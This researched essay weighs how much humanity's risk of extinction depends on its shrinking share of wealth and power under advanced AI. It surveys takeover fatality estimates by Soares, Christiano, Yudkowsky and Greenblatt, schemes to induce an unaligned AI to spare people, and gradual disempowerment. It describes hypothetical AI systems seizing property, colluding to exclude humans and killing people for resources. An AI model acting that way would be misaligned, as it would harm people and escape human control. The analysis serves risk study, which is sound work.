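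AI systems may also be much better than people at making agreements with each other. Filan suggests that they could predict one another by running detailed simulations. Assadi responds in the essay that they would still have secrets and struggle to bind their future selves. Neural networks are hard to inspect, and if rivals jointly built an AI to enforce a treaty, one of them could hide a back door in it. Assadi adds that a less sophisticated owner can live safely beside a much more sophisticated one. A man selling ice cream on a beach doesn't understand Amazon's legal structure or software, yet Amazon doesn't take his stock. Filan concludes from this that very few advances in coordination would be large enough to matter, though one still could be. But the ice-cream seller is also protected by a state that Amazon doesn't control, and people might not have that protection in an economy run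 by AI systems.

Filan questions whether fear of setting a precedent restrains behavior, since people kill pigs without worrying that AI might one day treat people the same way. Assadi answers that most people have never thought about being overtaken by AI, whereas AI systems will certainly know that better ones are coming. He also says that animals cannot take part in a mutual agreement not to kill, and concedes that his argument would be much weaker if people were attacking AI systems. That concession is in tension with Mohseni's advice to preserve people's ability to inflict losses on AI. The ability alone may do no harm, but if people used it, they could lose their place in the property system.

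Finally, Filan worries about a chain reaction, in which one AI seizes something from people and the others then have less reason to hold back. If each AI independently has a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing something, the chance that at least one does is 39 per cent among 100 AI systems and 92 per cent among 500. Assadi finds this somewhat concerning, and suggests that AI systems might police one another because each theft threatens them all. Ordinary law works in much this way, and the property system survives daily thefts. A breach would therefore probably have to be very large, or go unpunished, to start a chain reaction.

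Assadi says his argument requires many kinds of AI to develop gradually and become part of the existing legal system while they still depend on it. He thinks the most complete colonial seizures happened where those conditions were missing. One AI that quickly outgrew everything else would have no other owners to reassure. He puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself on a fixed stock of chips, at 5 to 10 per cent. He gives similar odds for an outcome like extinction or human slavery if AI systems receive property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. All these figures are rough personal guesses, and the last two combine extinction with something milder.

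### Old owners and new wealth

People could also lose most of their share without anyone breaking the law. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, compares them to the landed aristocracy at the start of the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, but within 100 to 200 years they had become a minor force. In many countries this happened peacefully.

According to Millidge, this happened because growth came from new kinds of capital, such as factories and railways, and mostly went to new firms. Old owners could not simply buy a share of everything. Even today an index fund mainly holds large, established companies and misses most start-ups. Landlords also did not know what to charge, because they could tell how much grain a field would yield but not how much a factory on it would earn. Industrialists therefore kept much of the gain and reinvested it. AI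 systems that could own things might likewise keep and reinvest much of what they earned with human investors' money. As managers, they would also understand the businesses far better than the shareholders did.

When growth is fast, even small losses to owners become important because they compound. Suppose people own the whole economy at first, and each time it doubles they keep what they had and receive half of the new wealth their capital produces, while AI systems keep the other half. After ten doublings, the economy is about 1,000 times larger and people own 5.6 per cent of it, but they are 58 times richer. After thirty doublings, their share is about 0.02 per cent and they are roughly 190,000 times richer. Millidge likewise expects people to live much better for a while as their share shrinks. In his view, their long-term survival depends on how strongly AI systems compete with one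 another and whether they want the same resources as people.

The essayist L Rudolf L expects existing wealth to matter more after advanced AI. Talent is hard to buy today. The rocket company Blue Origin started two years before SpaceX and had much more funding for most of its history, yet SpaceX far outperformed it. An AI with the abilities of a star researcher could be copied for anyone who could pay for the chips. People without capital would be unable to compete, because their labour would be worth little, and those who were rich at the start could keep their position permanently. States would also have less reason to look after citizens whose work they no longer needed.

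These forecasts differ mainly over who owns the AI. L Rudolf L treats AI as something that people with capital buy, so the buyers get its output. Millidge considers AI systems that save and invest for themselves. If AI systems were well aligned with their owners, the comparison with aristocrats would be much weaker, because they, unlike the new industrialists, would be working for the existing owners.

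Assadi's proposal would bring about something close to the world Millidge describes, in which AI systems own most property. Millidge expects this almost regardless of what people do, and paying AI systems wages would give them a legal way to acquire that property. The proposal would therefore leave humans with a smaller share, but it is meant to make any given share safer. This is a good trade if AI systems fear that they would be next to lose their property after humans, but a bad one if they can agree on a rule that excludes only humans.

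### Losing property a little at a time

Holding on to capital may be harder than acquiring it. An ordinary investor relies on account statements, news reports and courts. If AI can fake all the information that reaches someone's home, they may be unable to check a report that their shares have become worthless. Managers could also legally divert a company's wealth from small shareholders, by buying them out at a low price or by paying insiders large salaries instead of paying dividends. Governments that answered to AI systems could tax a family's land so heavily that only using it for a data centre would earn enough to pay the tax.

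None of this requires announcing that human property can be seized, so it might frighten other owners much less than open seizure would. Assadi's argument is therefore stronger against taking everything at once than against slow losses. Weaker AI systems would have some reason to object to fraud, since they could become victims too, but a predictable tax might hardly worry them.

When Filan asks about a war in which people lose a tenth of their property, Assadi says this is much more likely if AI systems have no property of their own. He expects wars and revolutions to continue either way, and some owners to lose what they have. He also says that one American plan to pressure Native peoples into selling most of their land was economically rational, though he doesn't call it just. So by his account, a stronger group can sometimes gain by taking a large part of what a weaker one owns.

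If each seizure takes a tenth of people's property, they have 35 per cent left after ten seizures and 0.5 per cent after fifty. Growth can make up for this if the seizures are far enough apart. At 2 per cent growth a year, recovering from one seizure takes a little over five years. At 18 per cent, the growth rate in Korinek and Suh's simulated AGI economy, it takes about eight months. At that rate, people could keep getting richer through a long series of partial expropriations, as long as food and energy prices did not rise just as quickly.

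### A break at no fixed percentage

If Assadi is right, the risk curve R(s) stays flat down to a very small share of wealth. People would be in danger only if their income fell below the subsistence share, which is a threshold for mass death rather than extinction.

If Assadi is wrong, the break comes when enforcement fails, and that could happen at any share. Let f be the probability that courts and police stop protecting human owners. Then

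R = (1 − f) × R₁ + f × R₂,

where R₁ is the risk of extinction while enforcement lasts and R₂ is the risk after it fails. Take invented values of 1 per cent for R₁ and 20 per cent for R₂. A society in which people own 0.1 per cent of all wealth and f is 5 per cent has a risk of about 2 per cent. One in which they own 20 per cent and f is 50 per cent has a risk of 10.5 per cent. The second society has 200 times the human share and five times the risk.

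The size of people's share might still affect the chance of expropriation. People who own very little can pay for fewer lawyers, guards and election campaigns, which makes their claims easier to ignore. But they also have less that is worth stealing. Nobody has measured which effect is larger, so we cannot tell whether the chance rises or falls as the share shrinks.

Humanity could also survive expropriation. Assadi points out that nearly all the matter people control lies outside their bodies, so an AI seeking resources could take almost everything without killing anyone directly. People would die if it also took the land, water and energy they live on. Once property rights were no longer enforced, their lives would depend on whether the AI systems left them enough.

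## What it would cost to spare a powerless humanity

R(0), the end of the risk curve, is the chance of extinction when AI systems hold effectively all power. At that point, people have nothing to bargain with, and no court will enforce their claims. They survive only if the AI systems choose to spare them, so the risk depends on what the systems would have to give up to do so and whether they would be willing to give it up.

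### Why an indifferent AI would kill people

In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that an AI truly indifferent to people would still destroy them, because living things contain energy and matter it could use. He recalls, but has not rechecked, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day of sunlight on the same area. The AI might also build a Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors that captures nearly all the Sun's light, and Earth would then freeze. Because the AI could both burn the biosphere and capture sunlight, the Sun's much greater energy gives it no reason to leave the biosphere alone.

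Soares adds that people who had just built one superintelligence could build another, which might become a serious rival. He thinks killing them would be easier than watching them closely enough to prevent this. He also doesn't expect trade to save them, since a capable enough AI could turn the matter in their bodies into better trading partners. Cars now do the work that horses did, and the remaining horses are alive because some people like having them.

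People would also be safe with an AI that enjoyed having them around. But Soares thinks making a superintelligence care about people even a tiny bit is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

### A billionth or a trillionth

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied in a comment on Soares's essay that the argument needs numbers. He guesses that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. Burning every living thing on Earth would release about as much energy as the Sun gives off in 50 millionths of a second, so the energy in the biosphere hardly matters on this scale. Christiano also thinks that even a moderately advanced civilisation could protect itself from people using much less than a trillionth of its resources.

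The largest loss to an AI that spared humanity would come from delay. Building up industry as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat, and Christiano guesses that keeping Earth livable would slow the AI down by more like a month than a year. Delay matters because the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach. A probe that left today at close to the speed of light could eventually reach galaxies that are now up to about 16 billion light-years away. Each year of waiting shortens that distance by about one light-year, so the reachable volume shrinks by about 3/(16 billion), or 2 parts in 10 billion, per year. A month's delay would put less than 2 parts in 100 billion of that volume out of reach.

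Christiano points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Most societies would spend far more than that to protect the environment, or to respect gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He sees many ways an AI could come to care slightly about the civilisation that created it. He could accept an estimate of 50 per cent for the chance that an AI would care at all, but not one as low as 10 per cent.

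Because sparing humanity would take so few resources, a slight wish for people to die would matter as much as a slight wish for them to live. Christiano still puts the chance that an AI takeover kills billions at about 50 per cent, an estimate of mass death rather than extinction. He thinks the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover is a war between AI systems that need to grow quickly or seize resources to win. Weak AI systems might also kill people to secure a takeover, and some systems might have goals that conflict with human survival, such as turning Earth into a giant data centre. He thinks AI systems could also kill people through pure indifference, but that this is less likely than the other causes.

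Soares answered that one AI might gain a decisive advantage so quickly that long fights over resources would never happen. He also thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans. But he suspected it would build an improved imitation of humanity instead of keeping the original, which he counts as killing us.

### Yudkowsky's $77

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, rebuts a popular argument for optimism in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. The argument is that superintelligences would leave Earth alone because the solar system has so much else to offer. Yudkowsky calculates what it would cost an AI to leave a hole in its Dyson sphere for Earth's sunlight. If R is Earth's radius, about 6,400 kilometres, and d is its distance from the Sun, about 150 million kilometres, Earth intercepts

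πR² / (4πd²) ≈ 4.5 × 10^−10

of the Sun's output. The same fraction of $170 billion, the fortune of the luxury-goods magnate Bernard Arnault, is about $77. Yudkowsky's point is that Arnault won't give you $77 just because he has $170 billion. Nor could people count on buying the sunlight through trade, since comparative advantage doesn't ensure that they produce more than they use up.

The comparison shows that needing few resources to spare people does not give an AI a reason to do so. An AI that places no value on people gains nothing by leaving the hole, so it will close the hole no matter how many resources it has. Arnault could spend $77 on an expensive biscuit, but Yudkowsky writes that this depends almost entirely on whether he wants to. Whether an AI would place some value on people is a separate question, which Yudkowsky deliberately leaves out of this argument.

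A critic in the comments on *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, another posting of the same essay, notes that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity. That is more than a million times $77, so it would have been right to predict that such a rich man would spare something for the less fortunate. Yudkowsky grants in the essay that Arnault may have done good, but argues that random generosity would be unlikely to reach any particular cause. Arnault could afford only about 2.2 billion gifts of $77, and there are far more things than that he could spend $77 on. But humanity is not a random cause for an AI that people built and trained, which is why Christiano expects such an AI to have some concern for humanity.

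The argument also depends on the AI always seeking more energy. Yudkowsky expects companies to keep building such systems, because they would treat an AI that sought no more energy than one small solar panel supplies as a failure and replace it. An AI that limits its own effort might also build another AI without that limit to do its work.

Yudkowsky's fraction is a share of one star's output, while Christiano's similar-looking fraction is a share of everything the AI could ever use. Keeping people alive also takes much less than all of Earth's sunlight. Human bodies run on about 100 watts each, or 800 gigawatts in total, which is 2 parts in 10^15 of the Sun's output. The sunlight that falls on the world's cropland is about 7 parts in a trillion of that output, equivalent to a little over a dollar of Arnault's wealth.

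### Greenblatt's estimate

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimates that if misaligned AI systems take over, the chance of human extinction is about 25 per cent and the expected death toll is about half of the people alive at the time. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative.

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Wider death toll |
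|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large fraction of people die, including the cases of extinction |
| AI systems that want to kill people or do something equivalent to them | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself | 5%, if expansion does not cause extinction | About 25% of people die in expectation, on the same condition |

The extinction figures add up to slightly less than 25 per cent. In the remaining 75 per cent of cases, Greenblatt expects about 35 per cent of people to die, which adds 26 percentage points and brings expected deaths to about half of humanity.

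The largest figure, for industrial expansion, comes from a chain of guesses. Greenblatt puts the chance that AI systems have at least a small motive to keep people alive at 85 per cent, and the chance that such a motive isn't enough at 20 per cent. The chance that a small motive exists and is enough is therefore about 70 per cent (0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68). He then allows for a 30 per cent chance that the motive is much larger, and for AI systems that don't want to expand quickly. After these adjustments, he estimates that expansion kills a large fraction of people in 25 per cent of takeovers and everyone in 15 per cent.

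Greenblatt counts extinction only if a takeover causes it within 300 years. His definition of death includes being changed into a very different person without informed consent, so some outcomes he counts as extinction would leave human bodies alive. Someone who willingly becomes an upload, a digital copy of a brain that runs on a computer, doesn't count as dead. His definition of takeover excludes AI systems that gain power through payments or trades they largely honour. The 25 per cent is therefore an estimate of R(0) after a seizure of power, and the risk could be quite different if people had given their power away.

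In an earlier comment under Soares's essay, Greenblatt gave a 50 per cent chance that a takeover kills more than 99 per cent of people, and a two-thirds chance that nobody survives in those cases, which implies a 33 per cent chance that a takeover causes extinction. He later lowered the first estimate from 50 per cent to about 20 per cent.

### Delay, impatience and races

Greenblatt's estimate depends on an AI having to give up very little to spare people. He thinks sparing them would probably delay its expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The AI could build industry at full speed until it could make shelters, move people into them, and then continue expanding. This expansion might boil the oceans and destroy all other life, so people could survive even if Earth became uninhabitable outside the shelters. In later comments on the post, he adds that keeping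 Earth intact and moving more of the growth into space would probably delay expansion by less than a year, and by three years at most.

| What the AI preserves | Greenblatt's estimate of the cost, as a share of all reachable resources |
|---|---|
| People as uploads only | About a trillionth, possibly less |
| People in shelters on a ruined Earth | Between the other two |
| Earth as a habitable planet | Probably less than a billionth |

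An impatient AI would lose much more by sparing humanity. If it discounted the future by 1 per cent a year, a month's delay would lose it about 0.08 per cent of everything it valued, or about 800,000 times a billionth. A slight concern for people would not be enough to make it accept that loss. Greenblatt replies that most kinds of impatience also make takeover less likely, because an impatient AI has less to gain from a distant future and more reason to accept a deal now.

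An AI system racing against others could lose even more by sparing people. Suppose two equal systems each double their industry every month, and one pauses for a month to build shelters for people. The other is then twice its size. If final shares follow relative size, the system that paused ends up with a third of all resources instead of half. It loses a sixth of all resources by sparing people, although the two systems together lose almost nothing. They could avoid this by agreeing to pause together, so the danger depends on whether AI systems can make and enforce such agreements.

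Finally, an AI might care slightly about people but never act on it. Greenblatt notes that people and organisations almost never pursue extremely small priorities well when these are unrelated to their other work. For a company with $100 billion in annual revenue, a billionth of that is $100, and few companies would spend time deciding how to use it. He thinks this kind of neglect is plausible but unlikely in an AI.

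### Payment from elsewhere

An AI that didn't care about people might still spare them if someone else gave it something in return. Greenblatt considers aliens the AI might meet later, who could reward it for doing so. He also considers acausal trade, in which parties who never communicate each do what the other wants because each can predict the other's behavior.

David Matolcsi describes one such scheme in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024). A civilisation that had aligned its own AI would use a small part of its resources to simulate many societies about to build advanced AI. A young AI that took over one of these societies couldn't tell whether its world was real. If the civilisation rewarded AI systems that spared their simulated people, an AI in the real world would also have a reason to spare people, in case it was in a simulation. Rolf Nelson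 suggested the idea on a message board in 2007, according to Matolcsi, and it later appeared briefly in the book *Superintelligence* as "anthropic capture".

Suppose the AI thinks there is one chance in a thousand that it is in a simulation, and that it would be rewarded for kindness there with a hundred-thousandth of a universe. The expected reward is 10^−8 of a universe, which is ten times what the AI would give up if sparing people takes a billionth of a universe.

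The scheme requires someone else to have succeeded where we failed. In a reply to Greenblatt's notes, one reader gives rescue by humans in other branches of the universe only about a 1 per cent chance. The reader expects that if humanity dies here, the same causes will kill it almost everywhere, leaving too few survivors with too little to offer. The reader gives rescue by aliens a 5 to 10 per cent chance. The aliens would have to care about these particular humans and not be equally satisfied with a trillion happy beings somewhere else.

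Buyers might also want something other than living people. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* suggests some would prefer perfect stored copies to a society that had spent millions of years in poor conditions. Greenblatt responds that it would be surprising if the highest bidder wanted to do something to people that those people considered as bad as death. Soares accepts that an AI might save people's brain states and sell them to aliens, but says he would count every plausible version of this as death.

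Much of Greenblatt's optimism comes from the prospect of trade with outside parties. In a later comment, he puts the chance that AI systems intrinsically care enough to spend a ten-billionth of their resources on people at 35 per cent. He puts the chance that trade would provide enough incentive at 75 per cent, provided that the AI cares about such trade and nobody offers more for a different outcome. If the two were independent, the chance that at least one holds would be 84 per cent, close to his original estimate of 85, though he accepts that they are correlated.

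If a reader rejected outside payment altogether, only the 35 per cent would remain, and the chance that a sufficient motive exists would fall from about 68 to 28 per cent. If the risk of extinction from industrial expansion rose in proportion to the chance that no such motive exists, industrial expansion would cause extinction after about a third of takeovers instead of 15 per cent.

### A share of the budget or a weak preference

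The main dispute in the comments under Greenblatt's post is about what it means for an AI to care slightly about people. Greenblatt means that the AI is willing to spend a small fraction of its resources on them, however large those resources turn out to be. A critic objects that slight concern could just as easily be a weak preference, which the AI would set aside whenever something better was available. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 per cent of the fruit budget on apples, unless they also want variety.

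Suppose that sparing people always means giving up a billionth of the galaxies an AI can reach. One AI is willing to give up as much as a millionth of its galaxies to keep people alive. Another gets 1,000 units of value from each galaxy it uses for its own projects, and 10 units from human survival.

| Galaxies within reach | Cost of sparing people | The AI with a budget for people | The AI with a weak preference |
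|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.001 galaxies | Would spend up to 1 galaxy, so spares them | Loses 1 unit and gains 10, so spares them |
| 1 billion | 1 galaxy | Would spend up to 1,000, so spares them | Loses 1,000 units and gains 10, so lets them die |
| 1 trillion | 1,000 galaxies | Would spend up to 1 million, so spares them | Loses 1 million units and gains 10, so lets them die |

The AI with a budget for people spares them at every scale, but the AI with a weak preference abandons them once it can reach more than 10 million galaxies, even though it prefers a universe with people to an otherwise identical one without them. Its behaviour below that scale would give no warning of this. Mohseni's finding that people need ever more alignment from an AI with insatiable goals follows similar reasoning, because that AI also weighs concern for people against everything else it could do with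 each unit of resources.

Diminishing returns would make the weak preference work more like a budget. If the value the AI got from its own projects rose with the logarithm of the number of galaxies it had, losing a billionth of them would reduce that value by the same amount whether it had a million or a trillion. The critic therefore argues that Greenblatt has implicitly assumed diminishing returns or a taste for variety.

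Greenblatt denies this because he thinks some motives aren't about finding the best arrangement of the universe's matter. He argues that even people with fairly utilitarian views probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy, and that most wouldn't exterminate aliens if sparing them meant giving up so little. He expects that an AI could similarly respect the wishes of people who already exist. Another commenter calls it bonkers to expect a superintelligence to ignore scale like this, since ignoring scale in general would badly damage its abilities. Greenblatt answers that advanced minds need not value each additional unit of resources equally, and that it isn't obvious they would.

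The critic adds that a slight preference for sparing people may not last through a long plan. If an AI has to choose to protect people at each of 1,000 steps, with a 99 per cent chance of doing so each time, the chance that it protects them at every step is about 0.004 per cent. An AI that decided once and kept to that decision would avoid this problem.

Greenblatt's reading seems to describe many people better, since they treat some harms as off limits instead of weighing them again each time they get richer. But nobody has shown that training gives AI systems such motives, or that the motives would last as the systems became much more capable. His 35 per cent estimate that AI systems would intrinsically care enough is a guess about this.

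### Concern that goes wrong

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that even a fixed share of an AI's resources would be enough. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they suppose that an AI devotes a millionth or a billionth of the universe to "free people getting what they want". They argue that its other preferences would distort this one. People who want to preserve nature might still remove the parasites that eat animals alive, and an AI that wanted to preserve humanity might make similar changes to us.

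The phrase could also mean many things. The AI might grant every wish, even one for humanity's destruction. It might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. Or it might give people a small habitable world but hold them to the values of the 2020s forever.

These examples support the claim that slight concern rarely produces a wonderful future, but they are weaker evidence about extinction. Humanity dies out if somebody wishes for it, and probably in the nematode paradise. People survive on the small world with frozen values, however badly they live. Yudkowsky and Soares offer the cases as illustrations, not forecasts, and expect that events would never begin to unfold this way. Greenblatt would also count some of the edited humans as dead under his definition, so the two sides disagree less about the outcomes than the word "extinction" suggests.

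### Nearly everyone or almost no one

John-Clark Levin argues that a takeover killing about half of humanity is unlikely. People who saw the oceans starting to boil would fight desperately, which would give an AI a reason to exterminate them. Levin also expects the systems that keep people alive to hold for a while and then fail suddenly, as when a pandemic overwhelms hospitals and deaths jump. Levin writes that about half of air crashes with at least one death kill everyone on board, and only a small minority kill a middling proportion. A rogue AI might also act irrationally and kill everyone even if this badly damaged its own interests, in which case we could learn little from calculations about lost galaxies.

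Levin gives a 29 per cent chance that AI either kills everyone or keeps a tiny fraction of people in zoo-like conditions, an 8 per cent chance that it kills between 1 and 99 per cent of people, and a 63 per cent chance that it kills less than 1 per cent. These probabilities are not conditional on takeover. Given takeover, Levin expects around 89 per cent of humanity to die. The probabilities above give that result if takeover occurs in all of the first two outcomes and none of the third, and if the second outcome kills half of humanity on average: (29 + 4)/37 ≈ 0.89.

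Levin differs greatly from Greenblatt on deaths, but their difference on extinction is harder to measure because Levin doesn't distinguish a few survivors in a zoo from none. Much of Levin's case also concerns people who still have enough power to resist. An AI might kill them to overcome that resistance on the way to R(0), but one that already had complete control would have no such reason to kill.

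### Where a threshold would lie

Let c be the fraction of its resources that an AI would lose by sparing people, and m the largest fraction it would give up for their sake. People survive its expansion if m is greater than c. If c is a billionth, they survive under an AI willing to give up a hundred-millionth, but not under one willing to give up only a ten-billionth. This sharp threshold is in the AI's motives and doesn't depend on the human share, s.

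Legal ownership of a small share of resources doesn't make people safer if they can't defend it. An AI unwilling to give up resources to spare them will take what they own, whether that is 10 per cent of everything or a millionth. An AI that is willing can take almost everything and still leave them enough to live on. The risk of extinction therefore stays about the same once human power is near zero, and its level depends on how likely AI systems are to care enough to spare people. Greenblatt guesses that this risk is 25 per cent if AI takes over.

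If people can defend their share, so that the AI would lose a further fraction d of its resources by killing them and taking it, the AI does better to spare them whenever m + d is greater than c. Because c is so small, even a small d could be enough. On the earlier rough figure of 2 parts in 10 billion for each year of delay, an AI would lose 2 billionths of everything if people could set its expansion back by ten years. That is ten times what it would lose by waiting a year to spare them, and would be enough to deter even an AI that cared nothing for them. This deterrent works only if the AI couldn't avoid the delay by killing people quickly, and if the threat didn't make it more likely to try.

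*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a model in which a misaligned and acquisitive superintelligence chooses between trading with people and stealing from them. It cooperates when people can credibly punish it for stealing. As the paper weakens people's position step by step, their welfare falls. But as long as they produce something the superintelligence wants, they can still make theft unprofitable by threatening to produce only enough for their own subsistence. This threat pushes a patient superintelligence to pay in advance for what it would otherwise steal.

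People with no power can't punish an AI or withhold anything from it, so only its motives protect them. As human power falls towards zero, the risk of extinction would therefore rise most sharply at the point where an indifferent AI no longer loses more by killing people than by sparing them. That point depends on what people can still defend or disrupt, so they could reach it while holding a large share of the world's wealth or a very small one.

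## How a falling share can feed its own decline

A small human share of power might keep shrinking. People who lose income also lose some of the political influence they could have used to protect their remaining income, so each loss can make the next one harder to prevent. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose its influence in this way, even if no AI system attacked people or tried to seize power.

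Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because these systems cannot run without people. People exert some influence deliberately, for instance by voting or boycotting a company, but they exert much more without trying. An employer has to offer wages that people will accept, and a government has to keep enough people willing to pay taxes and follow orders. Kulveit and colleagues think people overlook the influence that comes from being useful because nobody has ever lived without it.

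### What people contribute now

In the United States, workers have received about 60 per cent of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent of GDP. People therefore do most of the work, and what they buy determines much of what is produced. Farmers, drivers and baristas supply coffee because customers pay for it, and most customers can pay because they have jobs. If AI did the work, wages would disappear and firms would have less reason to make what people want. Strikes would lose their force, and an industry so harmful that people refused to work in it could use AI instead.

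Firms would probably hand over decisions to AI as well as tasks. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, describes a hypothetical corporate board that overrules its AI systems and then sees the share price plummet because the AI had the better strategy. The shift to AI can begin before AI is good enough to do the job. If people expect machines to take over a profession, fewer of them train for it, and employers then need the machines more.

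Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this need helped make states more responsive to their citizens. A government that wanted skilled workers and motivated soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd. A government could instead tax AI profits and use AI to replace its soldiers and officials and to detect unrest before it spread. People might still vote, but their government would lose less by ignoring the result.

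Culture, including beliefs, practices and art, has depended on people to pass it on. A belief that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them, which limited the harm it could do. If AI systems wrote, recommended and repeated most ideas, an idea could keep spreading however badly it affected people.

A minor example dates from early 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes behaved like a volatile, defensive character called Sydney. Users posted the conversations, newspapers covered them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Kulveit and colleagues report that even models from other companies adopt the character after a few lines of prompting. They see this as an early case of a cultural pattern that spreads because machines reproduce it easily. But Sydney first became famous because people found it fascinating, so the case doesn't show that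 a pattern can spread without human interest.

### How one loss leads to another

Economic losses weaken people politically. People without wages have less to give to unions and parties, and they pay less tax, so the government depends on them less. Meanwhile, companies with growing profits can lobby, donate to campaigns and buy media outlets.

Political losses then put people's remaining income at risk. Governments decide who may own property, which contracts the courts enforce, who pays tax and who receives benefits. A government that relied on AI companies for its revenue would lose little by cutting benefits or weakening the legal protection of human owners. People would then have even less money and influence to oppose the next cut.

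Taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income is the obvious remedy, and it would restore people's spending power. But it would also make citizens depend on the government's money when the government no longer needed theirs. People would be relying on the state to protect them from the economy just as the state was losing its own reasons to serve them, which Kulveit and colleagues call shifting the burden. Asking the state to regulate AI-made culture has a similar drawback, since it gives the government more control over what voters see and hear.

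For a while, tax systems might work against this decline. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026), a study of public finances in the European Union, notes that governments tax labour more heavily than capital. If labour's share of income falls, they lose revenue unless the economy grows enough to make up for it. Governments that rely on wage taxes therefore have a reason to keep people in work, at least until they find a way to tax AI. This early phase might not feel like a loss to most people. In the paper's baseline model, automation raises wages even as labour's share falls.

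Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence can travel between the state, the economy and culture in either direction, so these systems may not correct one another's failures as people often expect. They point to the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its profits to shape both government policy and public attitudes. But many governments, which still answered to voters who could get cancer, eventually restricted tobacco, and smoking fell. The example supports both the fear that one system can corrupt the others and the hope that they can correct it.

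### The comparison with oil states

Some governments already need little tax revenue from their citizens because they collect rents from a resource such as oil. Political scientists call these rentier states. Kulveit and colleagues use them as an example of what AI could do to politics. They say that untaxed citizens take less part in politics, and that the government uses its wealth to keep the army and the elite loyal. They cite earlier work for this but do not test it.

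*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) takes the comparison much further, claiming that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in "abject poverty". This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, high-income countries where life expectancy is nearly 80.

The statistical evidence on political rights is mixed. The political scientist Michael Ross, in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil exporters were more authoritarian, both inside and outside the Middle East. But countries with oil differ from others in many ways, so Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), followed individual countries over long periods. They found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they came to rely more on resources. Jørgen Juel Andersen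 and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that oil began to hinder democracy only in the 1970s, when many governments took control of the industry and its profits. Their reply fits the comparison with AI fairly well, because who receives the money matters in both cases.

*Do Oil Windfalls Improve Living Standards?* (Francesco Caselli and Guy Michaels, 2013), a study of Brazilian municipalities that received oil revenue, bears more directly on neglect. These local governments reported spending much more on public services, but services and household incomes improved far less than the reported spending would suggest, if they improved at all. Equatorial Guinea is a harsher case. It has exported large amounts of oil since the 1990s, yet about 7 in every 100 children there die before the age of five, roughly the same proportion as in much poorer Cameroon.

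Other governments have used such income well. Norway is the usual example, but it was already a democracy when companies found oil there in 1969, and it still taxes its citizens heavily, so the government has always depended on them. Botswana has held competitive elections since independence in 1966 while diamonds supplied much of its revenue, although the same party won every election until 2024. These cases suggest that institutions can survive such income if they are strong before it arrives.

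Qatar is hard to reconcile with the theory that states treat people well because they are useful. Its citizens pay no income tax on their wages and receive free schooling and healthcare, though they have little say in government. Foreigners, who are nearly nine tenths of the population, do most of the work and have far fewer rights. Citizenship has protected people there better than usefulness has. Employers need foreign workers as a group but can easily replace any one of them.

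Oil states are an imperfect test because they still need human soldiers, police and officials, and their rulers belong to the same society as their citizens. A government run largely by AI might lack both restraints. The evidence gives good reason to worry about political rights and some reason to worry about public services, but it includes no case of a government that didn't need its citizens letting them die out.

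### Whether extinction follows

Kulveit and colleagues conclude that gradual disempowerment could plausibly lead to human extinction. They reason that the loss of human power would be global and permanent, and that human flourishing requires substantial resources on a global scale.

The claim about resources concerns what people need to flourish, but a few thousand survivors would need only a tiny share of output. People could therefore lose everything they need to flourish, and billions could die, without humanity becoming extinct.

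The claim that the loss would be global and permanent supports the conclusion better. In the past, people could sometimes flee a country that failed them, and a state that couldn't feed its people eventually collapsed because it depended on them. An economy run by machines would not collapse when people starved. Permanence also gives small risks time to accumulate. If a powerless humanity faced a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction every year, it would have a 63 per cent chance of dying out within a thousand years. But the yearly risk might fall, for instance if the machine economy moved into space. For the argument to hold, some process would still have to take the land, water or air that the last survivors depended on.

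### People as costly dependants

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a coauthor of *Gradual Disempowerment*, described one such process in an August 2025 interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast. He thinks Western governments have treated people well for the last 200 or 300 years because the governments needed them. Once people have no work to offer, they can improve their position only by campaigning for a larger share of what AI produces.

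Duvenaud thinks the state would collapse if 30 or 40 per cent of people had nothing to do but protest and could do so as effectively as people can today, so he expects any party in power to restrict protest. Governments would also lose an old reason to leave people free, which is that workers need to move around and run their own affairs.

People living on a fixed pool of payments would also have reasons to turn on one another. Duvenaud compares them to baby birds cheeping for food, where the others lose whatever one gets. He concedes that they might instead unite and win a larger pool.

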